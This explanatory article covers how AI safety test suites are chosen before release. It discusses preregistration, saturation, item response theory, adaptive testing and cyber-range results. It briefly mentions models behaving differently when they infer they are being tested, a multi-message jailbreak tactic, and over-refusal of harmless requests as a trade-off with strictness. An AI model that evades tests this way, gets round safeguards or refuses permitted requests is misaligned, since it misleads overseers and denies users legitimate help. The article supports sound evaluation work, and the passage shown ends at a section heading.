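# Choosing AI safety test questions in advance when models and threats change before the results

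## Why safety tests are chosen before the model is known

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can do dangerous things or tends to do them. AI companies, government institutes and outside firms run these tests on each new model before its release. In many tests, the model receives a question or task, and a person or program scores the response by a rule. In others, known as red-teaming, testers act as attackers and try to get the model to behave harmfully.

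Safety test results inform whether a model is ready to deploy, which safeguards ship with it and what the next round of safety training should focus on, according to *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The guide explains that when a company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on a set of tests that someone built. The people who built those tests usually chose the questions before the model existed in its final form.

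An item is one test question or task and the rule for scoring its answer. A suite is the set of items given to a model in one evaluation. Evaluators usually draw a suite from a larger pool called the item bank.

### From the first draft to the release decision

Work on a test suite starts from a worry, for instance that a model might help a novice make a biological weapon. Testers turn the worry into items and write the scoring rules. They then try the items on earlier models, called reference models, and use the answers to estimate how hard each item is and how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. This step is called calibration. Next they freeze the suite, so that the items, scoring rules and pass mark no longer change. Weeks or months later the new model arrives, the testers run the suite on it, and someone decides whether to deploy it.

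According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company runs a suite of evaluations on a model before deploying it, and decides before testing which levels of performance would indicate that the model may have reached a new tier of risk. OpenAI treats these tests as proxies. Some can help rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, but a high score does not establish that it has, so OpenAI also considers expert red-teaming and outside evaluations. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

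In practice, developers also test unfinished versions of a model during training, and a model may be deployed inside the company before the public can use it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* deals separately with research, internal deployment and external deployment.

Some testers also use existing conversations instead of writing test questions. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method from OpenAI that starts with real conversations between users and an earlier model, stripped of identifying details, so the questions are older than the model being tested. The testers cut each conversation off after a user's message and let the new model write the next reply. They search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, fix a grading procedure for each kind and estimate how often each will occur. The company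 can consider these estimates when it decides whether to release the model. If it does, the testers run the same graders on real traffic to check how accurate the estimates were.

### Why the questions come first

The most mundane reason is that safety tests take a lot of work to design. For *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026), a team of AI researchers, psychometricians, psychologists and behavioural scientists picked 28 tendencies, including risk aversion and the need for power. They defined each one from the existing literature, wrote a scoring guide with seven levels and worked examples, and checked one another's drafts. A language model then produced more than 8,000 items from prompts that the team had refined by trial and error. Items have therefore become easy to produce, but working out what they should measure still takes a lot of work, and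 few teams could redo it between the end of training and the launch.

Running the items costs money too. Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, cite a 2023 figure of over 4,000 GPU hours, or $10,000 in fees, to run a single model through all of HELM, a broad academic collection of tests. Calibration multiplies the cost because every reference model must also answer the items.

Secrecy is another reason to choose test questions early. A model that saw a question during training may reproduce the answer, and its score then reflects memory. For this reason, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how models behave on safety tests, uses items that the company keeps private. Testers who work this way can't ask the public for replacement items the week before a launch, so they need to have them ready. Gray Swan does take its attacks from public red-teaming competitions,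 but it can use them only after a competition has been held.

Choosing test questions in advance also makes it easier to compare models. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) describes the traditional benchmark as a fixed test set that researchers reuse to keep evaluations comparable. If two versions of a model answer different questions, the gap between their scores may come from the questions rather than the models. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), which concerns learned simulators that AI systems use for planning, recommends running the old and new versions on the same fixed cases and adding newly discovered hazards to that set.

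The last reason is public trust. Outsiders cannot inspect everything, and companies have some good reasons for this. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that part of the information behind its safety work could help malicious actors and part is commercially sensitive. The company's answer is to give outside evaluators deep access and let them report their conclusions. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) also presents third-party assessments as a way to validate safety claims and guard against blind spots. *Towards Safe World Models* asks developers to declare their acceptance thresholds before they look at the final results. Preregistration, a dated public record of the test plan made before the results exist, extends this idea to the whole evaluation. The date shows readers who will never see the test items that the company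 committed to the test before it knew the score.

### What can change before the result

These reasons all favour choosing tests early, but doing so relies on nothing important changing before the results come in. The model, the world around it or the tools used to measure it could change.

A change in the model matters most when it is a capability jump, meaning that the new model is much stronger than the ones testers used to choose or calibrate the items. Suppose a team has built 100 hacking exercises. The best reference model solves 40 of them, and the new model solves all 100. The team now knows that the new model is better, but not how much better or whether it could break into a well-defended bank, because no exercise was that hard. This is an extreme case of saturation, in which the best models score too alike to be told apart by a suite. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among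 its limitations that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale.

A safety test result can become outdated even if the model doesn't change. Suppose a red-team suite contains every attack the testers knew of in the spring, and in the summer someone discovers that a forbidden request gets through if the user spreads it over ten innocent-looking messages. The spring result was correct when the testers reported it, but it no longer describes what a user can get out of the model. New groups of users or new tools can also make a result outdated, for example when a company gives a chat assistant access to people's email. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves a goal from February 2026 in which the company acknowledged that it might one day face attackers more sophisticated than its testing methods at the time could simulate. OpenAI treats a single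 round of capability testing as a lower bound because the software around a model and the techniques for getting the most out of it keep improving.

Changes in the test itself are easier to overlook. In many test suites, a language model grades the replies. Suppose a company switches to a stricter grader between two evaluations of the same model. The old grader passed any reply that opened with a refusal, even if it went on to give half of a dangerous recipe. The new grader fails such replies, so the safety score drops even though the model hasn't changed. Scores can also shift when the interface changes or when test items leak into training data. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of how evaluations fail, note that the success of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) depends on the evaluator and on how many attempts the attacker has. They want testers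 to fix the number of attempts beforehand and to lock the versions of what they test.

Changes in the world and in the test instrument both count as external shocks because they happen outside the model. They tend to coincide with a jump in the model's capability. A stronger model gets new tools, and testers upgrade the grader when they find it too crude for the model's answers. If the score then changes, there are several possible explanations, and testers can't tell from the score alone which is right.

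### What a model can do and what it tends to do

How much a capability jump damages a test suite depends on what the suite was meant to measure. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) draws on a philosophical account in which a system can do something if it would reliably succeed at it when it "tried". *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) defines propensities as systematic tendencies in a model's behaviour, such as biases or personality-like traits. A capability test might check whether a model can write working malware, while a propensity test would check whether it does so for a stranger who asks politely. A release decision needs both kinds of evidence, but the field's vocabulary is loose. Anthropic reserves the term "safety eval" for tests of tendency, while the risk tiers in OpenAI's governance framework mostly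 describe capabilities.

When a new model is much more capable than earlier ones, capability test scores move in a predictable direction. The stronger model passes more items, and the test runs out of hard ones. Testers can anticipate this and add items that no current model can solve.

Tendency tests offer no such guidance. A stronger model might recognize and refuse a disguised request that fooled its predecessor, or understand and comply with a coded request that its predecessor could not read. Tendencies also don't fit a simple scale from bad to good, because too much of one can be as harmful as too little. For example, a model that refuses to tell a worried parent the normal dose of a children's medicine has also failed. Williams and colleagues note that models sometimes infer that they are being tested and behave differently because of it.

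Confusion is worst when a model seems well behaved only because it is weak. Yu and colleagues point out that GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2, a much older and weaker model, because GPT-5 is able to produce harmful outputs, such as weapon designs, that GPT-2 cannot. GPT-2's clean record on weapons is therefore no evidence of restraint. When a jump in capability makes such outputs possible, the tendency to produce or withhold them shows for the first time, and the reference models' answers are close to useless for predicting it.

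Romero-Alvarado and colleagues warn that when test situations vary in difficulty, the results reflect a model's capability as well as its tendencies. They propose writing items so easy that skill does not decide the outcome. This works well for the tendencies they study, such as a preference for red objects over blue ones. It is harder to see how it would work for something like the covert sabotage of a large software project, where only a capable model gets far enough for its tendencies to matter.

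### Commitment against flexibility

If the frozen suite is out of date, testers could write a new one once the model exists, but they could then see the model, and perhaps its results, while choosing the questions. This makes cherry-picking possible, which means choosing items, analyses or reports because of the results they give. Cherry-picking does not require bad faith. Suppose a tester rereads the 12 items that a model failed, finds that four have ambiguous wording, and drops them. Nobody rereads the 88 items that the model passed, some of which are probably just as ambiguous. The score goes up, even though the tester could defend each deletion. Some people may instead prefer a failure, such as a critic of the company or a firm that sells red-teaming.

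Selection can also happen at publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's reasoning on behalf of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. The reviewers disclosed these terms and changed none of their conclusions during the publication process, and Anthropic redacted nothing. Still, a company with such a veto could let favourable reviews be published and keep the public from learning of unfavourable ones.

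Even when the test items are fixed in advance, a developer can still select a model to fit them. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raised this objection to the system card for Claude 4, Anthropic's public report on its tests of that model. The card describes running the same tests on many snapshots of the model during training and using the results to guide the training. From this, nostalgebraist infers that there also seems to be a rule, which the card does not state, to continue until enough of the tests pass. If a developer did follow such a rule, the released model would pass because it had been selected to, and its pass would be weak evidence of anything else.

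The main difficulty in choosing safety tests is balancing commitment with flexibility. A test suite fixed early may be uninformative about the model being tested, while testers who choose a suite late may pick only tests that give the results they want.

Much real work falls between the two. Williams and colleagues froze their predictions for one model, GPT-5.4, before they inspected the measurements that would test them, but the predictions included a change to the method that the team had made after the model's release. They disclose this, so readers can decide how much less weight to give the predictions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a decision with more at stake. The company first judged that its Astra model might reach a critical level of hacking ability. After gathering more evidence and running additional evaluations, it concluded that the model did meet the threshold,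 the first of its models to do so. Refusing further tests to keep to an earlier plan would have been foolish. Because the result obliged OpenAI to put stronger safeguards on its own product, there is little reason to suspect that it chose the extra tests to get a convenient answer. If the same tests had cleared the model, outsiders would have had good reason to ask who chose them and when.

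## When a test question tells models apart

Before testers freeze a suite, they can use item response theory to estimate how poorly the suite would work on a much stronger model. Item response theory is a set of statistical methods that psychologists and exam designers developed for human test-takers. It assumes that each answer depends on both the test-taker's ability and the question's properties, and it estimates the two separately.

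### The chance of passing one item

The two-parameter item response model describes each item with two numbers. It gives the chance P that an AI model passes the item as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ (the Greek letter theta) is the AI model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is the item's discrimination. The expression exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. When ability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and P is one half. As ability rises above difficulty, P climbs towards 1 along an S-shaped curve, and a sets how steeply it climbs. On an item with a = 1.5, an AI model one unit above the difficulty passes 82% of the time, and one three units above passes 99% of the time. With a = 0.5, it takes three units to reach 82%.

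Ability has no natural unit, so analysts usually fix the scale to give the reference models an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A model at θ = 3 is then three standard deviations above the average reference model. On safety tests, "ability" has a looser meaning. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted the formula to the answers of up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. They counted an answer as a pass if the benchmark rewards it, which in most of these suites means refusing a harmful request. Ability on such a suite means how strictly a model refuses, and a difficult item is a harmful request that only the strictest models refuse.

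When every model answers the same questions, a plain average works about as well as the formula. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) applied a simpler version of the formula to 22 data sets in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*. In a shorter online account of the work, they report that estimated abilities and average scores correlated at 0.99 on a data set of toxic comments. The formula becomes useful when models answer different questions. To test this, the team set aside one model for each data set and scored it on 50 subsets of hard questions and 50 of easy ones. The ability estimates agreed with the figure from the full data set, but the average scores often did not, because they changed with the difficulty of the subset.

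Researchers disagree about whether a, an item's discrimination, is worth estimating. The simpler Rasch model gives every item the same discrimination. Truong and colleagues found that letting it vary did not improve their predictions, probably because they had too few models to estimate it well. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that discrimination varied roughly tenfold within each of their eight benchmarks, and their statistical tests rejected the Rasch model on all of them. They too had few test-takers compared with human testing, where thousands is normal, which made their estimates less reliable. When they split the models into two halves and picked the 25 items that discriminated best in one half, those items kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination in the other half on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench, both collections of harmful requests. Assumptions that limit extreme estimates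 raised these figures to 68% and 76%. A tester who fills a suite with the best-looking items should expect them to discriminate less well on the next model than they did in calibration, even if that model is no stronger.

### Forty items, placed two ways

An item's information measures how much its answer narrows the estimate of a model's ability. In the two-parameter model it is

I = a²P(1 − P)

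P(1 − P) is largest, at 0.25, when a model has an even chance of passing, and it shrinks towards zero as a pass or a fail becomes certain. Information is proportional to the square of discrimination, so doubling discrimination quadruples the information. If a model's answers are independent given its ability, the information from different items adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is one over the square root of the sum.

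Suppose a suite has 40 items, each with a = 1.5 and difficulty 0, so the average reference model has an even chance of passing each one. For a new model at θ = 0, each item contributes 1.5² × 0.25 = 0.5625 to the information, for a total of 22.5 and a standard error of 0.21. A model at θ = 3 passes each item 99% of the time, so each item contributes only about 0.024. The total is slightly below 1, and the standard error is 1.01, nearly five times as large.

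The testers could instead place 20 items at difficulty 0 and 20 at difficulty 3. The table gives the standard error for both designs.

| Ability of the new model | 40 items at difficulty 0 | 20 at difficulty 0, 20 at difficulty 3 |
|---|---|---|
| θ = 0 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| θ = 1.5 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| θ = 3 | 1.01 | 0.29 |

Spreading the difficulty protects the testers against a capability jump but loses precision if no jump comes. In that case, the standard error is 0.29 instead of 0.21, and the testers would need 77 items split this way to recover the lost precision. If the new model lands at θ = 3, the spread suite measures it as well as it would have measured an ordinary model. A suite made only of items at difficulty 0 would need 480 of them to do the same. The two designs are equally precise at θ = 1.5, halfway between the difficulties, so the choice depends on how likely the testers think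 a jump beyond that point is. At θ = 6, even the spread suite has a standard error of 1.42, and the testers are again mostly guessing.

These figures make the narrow suite look better than it is, because a model at θ = 3 has a 64% chance of passing all 40 items at difficulty 0, and a perfect score puts no upper limit on ability. To get an estimate anyway, analysts often assume that abilities follow a bell curve centred on the average reference model, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues do. On this suite, that assumption gives a perfect score an estimate of about 2.2, whether the model's true ability is 3 or 30. Someone who sees the estimate but not the answers could easily take it for a modest improvement.

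A release decision may not require an accurate estimate of ability. If the company only wants to know whether a model has crossed a danger threshold at θ = 3, it can use only items with a difficulty of 3. A model at θ = 0 will fail nearly all of them and a model at θ = 6 will pass nearly all of them, so the answer is clear in both cases. This design works well for a single threshold, but it is less good at showing how fast models are approaching it, and it requires knowing which items have a difficulty of 3.

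### Items that every reference model fails

Calibration can estimate an item's difficulty only if some reference models pass it and others fail it. If all of them fail, a difficulty of 40 fits the data as well as a difficulty of 4, and the estimate increases without limit. If all of them pass, the estimate decreases without limit for the same reason.

Researchers usually discard items on which every model scores the same. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues started with 5,255 items and kept 5,067 after removing these and items without valid answers. Truong and colleagues also dropped questions that drew identical results from all their models. This is sensible for a study of existing models, because an item that every model fails contains no information about how they differ. But the filter also removes items that a suite meant to judge the next model may need. After a capability jump, items that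 every earlier model passed are still useless, while those that every earlier model failed may be the only ones that separate strong models from each other.

Testers could keep the failed items in a separate reserve, outside the ability estimate, and report how many a new model solves. They would first need to check that the items are solvable. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) cites a warning from OpenAI that in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, many of the tasks that models often failed had faulty checks that rejected working solutions. Testers learn nothing from a broken item, however capable the model, so a person should solve each reserve item, or at least confirm that the grader accepts a correct answer.

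Testers who hold questions in reserve still don't know how difficult those questions are. One way to estimate a question's difficulty is to predict it from the wording. Truong and colleagues call this amortized calibration, because the work of learning to predict is spread over all later questions. They passed each question through a language model, Llama-3-8B, to get 4,096 numbers that represent the question's content. They then used the answers of 172 models to fit a linear formula that turns those numbers into a difficulty. The predicted difficulties accounted for the models' answers about as well as difficulties from ordinary calibration did, both on the data used for fitting and on held-out data. Testers can therefore estimate a new question's difficulty without collecting reference answers to it.

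However, the researchers had dropped the questions with identical results, so the predictor was never trained on a question that every model failed. It learned what makes a question hard for some models and not for others, and the study did not test whether its predictions hold for questions too hard for all of them. The researchers also suggest that "difficulty" may reflect how much a question differs from the text a model was trained on, but they leave this hypothesis to future work. If they are right, a question's difficulty depends partly on the reference models' training data, and a "hard" question could be easy for a new model trained on different text, even if that model is no more capable in general.

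The same team trained a language model to write questions at a requested difficulty. On held-out data, its questions missed the requested difficulty by 0.15 units on average. The predictor itself supplied the difficulty of the new questions, so this figure shows only that the model learned to write questions the predictor rates close to the requested difficulty. A better check used real answers to newly written questions in the style of AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark. Abilities estimated from the new questions correlated at 0.81 with abilities estimated from the originals. This is encouraging for adding questions to an item bank at its existing difficulty, but the check used only eight test models, none of them much more capable than earlier models.

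The other remedy is to ask experts. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), sorts cyber tasks into four levels of expertise, from technical non-expert to expert. AISI has also measured difficulty by the time a human expert needs for a task. Both methods work before any model has passed a task, which is when calibration fails.

But tasks that are harder for people may not be harder for models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on FrontierCyber, a suite of attacks on real software and hardware with four difficulty tiers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium ones and 39% of the Hard ones. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 14%, 15% and 17%, so its success rate rose slightly with the labelled difficulty. Chance could explain some of this if the tiers are small. Still, a tester who had used the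 labels as values of b would have misjudged where the suite was informative. Neither model solved a challenge in the top tier, Elite, which suggests that the suite could still measure some further improvement.

Ranking tasks by how long they take people also doesn't show when models will be able to do them. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of cyber task models could handle was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models soon improved faster than that too. A team that had used the November estimate to choose its hardest tasks would have seen models solve them all sooner than it expected.

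### How often benchmarks run out

Akhtar and colleagues measured saturation across 60 text benchmarks, most of them tests of capability. They took the best score on each benchmark, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅, and compared the gap between them with its standard error, SE:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 when the top five models tie and falls towards 0 as the gap between their scores grows relative to the noise. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation (an index of at least 0.7), and 14 of those reached 0.9.

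The finding that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated depends heavily on how the researchers calculated the noise. The standard error of a score normally shrinks with the square root of the number of items, but the researchers replaced the number of items with its square root to stop a few enormous test sets from dominating the results. For example, the best model might score 95% on a 400-item benchmark and the fifth 91%. The adjusted method treats the 400 items as 20 and gives a saturation index of 0.78, which counts as high. With all 400 items, the index is 0.007, which counts as very low, and an ordinary significance test would tell the two models apart. When the researchers used the full number of items, the ranking of benchmarks barely changed, with a correlation of 0.92, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five saturation bands. Their evidence about which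 benchmarks are more saturated than others is therefore much stronger than their evidence that nearly half are saturated.

Larger test sets had lower saturation, partly because of how the index is built: more items mean a smaller standard error and a larger R. The result also fits the information calculation, in which every item adds some information, but easy items can add so little that the earlier example needed 480 of them.

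Age had a modest effect. Among benchmarks under two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those over five years old, and the trend was not statistically significant on its own. Age and test size did stand out when the team considered all the factors together. The figure for young benchmarks is more worrying for someone choosing a suite today, because it means that more than two in five recent benchmarks already failed, by the study's measure, to separate the best models.

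Expert-curated benchmarks were less saturated than others of comparable age. This fits the idea that experts write items closer to the limit of what models can do, but the effect of curation is hard to isolate because the curation groups differed in age overall.

The researchers found similar saturation in benchmarks with public and private test data, and they advise designers not to rely on secrecy alone. However, their sample had 56 public benchmarks and only four private ones, so the study can't rule out a large benefit from secrecy. If secrecy cut the risk of saturation from one half to one quarter, on average one of the four private benchmarks would be saturated instead of two, and nobody could distinguish that difference from luck. A better reason to doubt that secrecy would protect a suite from a capability jump is that hiding the items stops a model from memorizing the answers, but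 a much stronger model can answer them without memorization.

The index also doesn't separate benchmarks that are too hard from those that are too easy, which matters when a jump may be coming. It depends on the gap between the top models, so a benchmark where five models all score about 10% can look as saturated as one where all five score about 98%. Akhtar and colleagues call the low-scoring case stagnation and note that such a benchmark may become useful again when models improve. A team that retired every suite with a high index would discard its hardest items along with its easiest, much as the calibration filter does.

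### From no successes to every completed run

Cyber tests in 2026 showed how quickly models can start to solve hard test items. In April, AISI tested models on a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into. The range, called The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It also passed 73% of AISI's expert-level tasks, none of which any model could complete before April 2025.

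AISI then built harder ranges, the hardest of which it named Zero Energy. The Last Ones was a small, weakly defended network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes Zero Energy as a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at it. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. The range had taken five months to build, and AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected it to "hold for a lot longer".

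*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists many caveats from AISI. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, so the results show what the models can do, not what the public could get from them. The network had automated protection on its machines but no security staff, human or AI, to notice and respond to an intrusion. Some Windows defences were off for technical reasons, and the software lacked patches from recent months. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, and the models only had to recover one administrator's password data. A router fault also let them pose as machines inside the network and skip an intended stage of the attack.

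These caveats weaken claims about real companies much more than they weaken the comparison between models. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably faced the same missing defenders and faulty router, and it still failed. The router also shows that people who build an item can misjudge its difficulty even when they are sure of its design. Zero Energy as it ran was easier than the range AISI had planned, and nobody could have learned that from the plan.

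If AISI had calibrated the range on GPT-5.6 Sol alone, it would have seen no successes and could not have estimated the range's difficulty, and a standard pipeline would have deleted the item. The experts' expectation was also wrong. Building the range was still the right decision, because it showed a jump that an easier range would probably have hidden. A suite that stopped at The Last Ones might have shown only that the new models finished it more often than Mythos Preview did.

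After the jump, success rates on Zero Energy are of little further use for comparing models. GPT-6.2 Astra passed all twelve runs, which is compatible with any true success rate from about 78% upwards, so the result sets a lower bound on its ability but no upper bound. Time and cost can still separate models on this range. Zorz reports that the median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Testers who record time and cost from the start can still compare models after they all pass.

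Partial credit helps tell models apart before any of them passes. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, which is far more informative than its seven failures in ten attempts. If testers record completed steps, they can use an unsolved range to rank the reference models and see roughly how far each is from the end, and transcripts of the runs can add detail. But a model can't attempt a late step until it has got past the earlier ones, so adding up the steps' information as if they were independent would make the estimate look more precise than it is.

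Other sources also report that tests become outdated quickly. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Stanford's AI Index on evaluations "intended to be challenging for years" that saturate within months. It also quotes a co-founder of Armadin, a red-teaming firm whose AI agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. Armadin has a commercial interest in the idea that standard tests are obsolete, but AISI does not, and it spent five months on a test that failed to last.

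Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that it will become more expensive to keep replacing test items as models improve. In their economic model, as in item response theory, an item is most useful when its difficulty is close to the ability of the best models. As models improve, new items must be harder, and fewer people can write them. The model assumes, rather than derives, that the cost of each new item rises at an increasing rate. The paper supports this assumption with pay data from micro1, a platform that recruits experts for AI work, which show that scarce expertise commands a premium. That makes rising costs plausible, but hourly pay doesn't establish what an item of a given difficulty costs, especially now that AI can help write the items. This matters when budgeting a suite because items at difficulty 3 may cost many times as much as those at difficulty 0,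 while the insurance example priced them the same.

### Why safety needs more than one scale

So far we have assumed that one number describes a model's ability. This simplification may be tolerable for hacking, but for safety as a whole it can give precise answers that are wrong.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated each model's ability separately on each of their eight benchmarks, then looked for a smaller number of underlying traits, or factors, that could explain the pattern. They used the 134 models with complete scores. One factor explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They called the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

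The clearest result is that models better at refusing harmful requests also tended to over-refuse, which means turning down harmless requests that look harmful, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. Both correlated negatively, between −0.67 and −0.77, with ability on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering the harmless requests.

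An average across such tests can hide the difference between models. Suppose a suite has 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. Model A refuses 95 of the harmful requests and answers 60 of the harmless ones. Model B refuses 75 and answers 80. Both score 77.5%, although A is far stricter. With 150 harmful requests and 50 harmless ones, and the same rates, A would have scored 10 percentage points higher than B. A developer who set the mix after seeing the answers could therefore choose which model won without rewriting any of the requests.

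Reversing one of the scores makes the average more coherent. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues averaged HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard without reversing any of them, a test of 25 items chosen to suit each model reproduced the full ranking with a correlation of 0.79. When they reversed OR-Bench-Hard, so that all three scores rose as a model refused more, the correlation rose to 0.96. The reversed average is a good measure of strictness, but it rewards a model for refusing harmless requests, which no one wants. Statistical methods can find a scale on which models differ reliably, but people must still judge whether a higher score is better, and they should do so before the results arrive.

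It is not certain that safety needs exactly three scales. Some of the team's criteria favoured two factors, and the team treats only "at least two" as a firm conclusion. The groups also differ in how their benchmarks are graded. A language model judges the answers on all four refusal-strictness benchmarks, while simple text matching scores both contextual-harm benchmarks. Part of what looks like a separate trait could therefore be a difference in what the graders count as a refusal. The trade-off between refusal and over-refusal is a more reliable finding, because shared graders would not easily explain why strict models do badly on harmless requests.

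Good predictions are weak evidence that one ability scale is enough. Truong and colleagues fitted a single ability per model across 22 data sets that mixed capability and safety. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this scored 0.83 on held-out answers, and fitting a separate ability for each data set raised the score only to 0.87. But their own comparison with simpler methods indicates that much of this success came from knowing which questions were hard. A formula can predict most answers correctly because most models fail the hard questions, and still give little information about how two models differ.

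A suite chosen in advance therefore needs hard items for each trait, in case later models reach that level. If testers divide the 40 items of the earlier example among three traits and split each share between difficulties 0 and 3, the standard error on each trait is about 0.51 for a model at either level. Returning to the earlier 0.29 on all three traits takes 120 items, half of them at a level that perhaps no reference model has reached.

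## Choosing the next question from the answers so far

A fixed suite that covers several levels of ability wastes many of its items, because a new model will be at only one of those levels. Adaptive testing avoids most of this waste by using a fixed rule to choose each item based on the answers so far, so a strong model soon gets hard items and a weak one gets easy items. Educational testers developed the method for people, and several research teams have since tried it on language models.

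Testers still have to write items for every level, since they don't know which level the new model will reach. But they can skip running most of those items, which helps most when they test many models or many training snapshots of one model.

### One run, step by step

The program starts with an estimate of the model's ability, usually 0, the average of the reference models. It chooses the item that gives the most information at that estimate. If all items discriminate equally, this is the one whose difficulty is closest to the estimate. The model answers, the grader marks a pass or a fail, and the program re-estimates the ability from all the answers so far. It then chooses the most informative remaining item at the new estimate. The run ends when it meets a stopping rule, such as a set number of items or a small enough standard error.

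Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, use a common formula for the update. The new estimate is the value of θ that solves

θ = Σ aⱼ(xⱼ − Pⱼ(θ))

where the sum runs over the items given so far, xⱼ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and Pⱼ(θ) is the chance that a model of ability θ passes item j. A surprising answer moves the estimate more than an expected one. The θ on the left comes from the bell-curve assumption described earlier, here with a standard deviation of 1, and keeps the estimate near 0 while there are few answers. The standard error is

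SE = 1 / √(1 + Σ aⱼ²Pⱼ(1 − Pⱼ))

Suppose a bank has several items at each difficulty from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5, all with a = 1.5. A run might begin like this:

| Item | Difficulty | Answer | New estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | pass | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.5 | pass | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 1 | fail | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.5 | pass | 0.83 | 0.58 |
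| 5 | 1 | fail | 0.64 | 0.53 |

The model's ability seems to be between 0.5 and 1, so the program keeps choosing items with difficulties in that range. If the testers chose to stop at a standard error of 0.3, the run will end after about 19 items. The earlier suite, with 20 items at difficulty 0 and 20 at difficulty 3, needed all 40 for about the same precision because half of them were too hard for this model.

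The percentage of items passed means little in an adaptive test. The program keeps choosing items that the model has an even chance of passing, so strong and weak models both pass about half. Testers have to report the ability estimate instead, or use it to predict what share of the whole item bank the model would have passed.

### What the testers fix in advance

Before the model arrives, the testers fix the item bank, the difficulty and discrimination of every item, the starting estimate, the selection rule, the update formula, the grader and the stopping rule. They don't know which items the model will get, because the program chooses them based on the model's answers. This isn't cherry-picking, since the testers make no choices once the run has started. Afterwards, anyone who has the bank, the rules and the model's answers can replay the run and check that the program gave the right items.

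Some selection rules pick items partly at random, which makes the replay harder. ATLAS, a system that Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) present in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, draws each item after the first at random from the five most informative ones, so that it doesn't rely too heavily on one type of item. On each benchmark, the average item went to at most 12% of the models, which also helps to keep the items secret. Testers who use such a rule should record the random seed (the number that determines the draws) before the run, because otherwise they could repeat the test with new seeds until they liked the result.

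If the calibration is right, choosing items this way doesn't favour any model. A model that passes gets harder items, and the formula takes their difficulty into account. However, adaptive tests depend on calibration more than fixed suites do. Two models in the ATLAS study typically shared only 11% to 23% of their items, so comparing their scores depends almost entirely on the estimated difficulties.

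If calibration overestimates the discrimination of some items, the program selects those items more often, calculates too small a standard error from the inflated values and stops too early. If the items in the example had a true discrimination of 1 instead of 1.5, the standard error after 20 of them would be about 0.4, but the program would calculate just under 0.3.

### How many items the tests save

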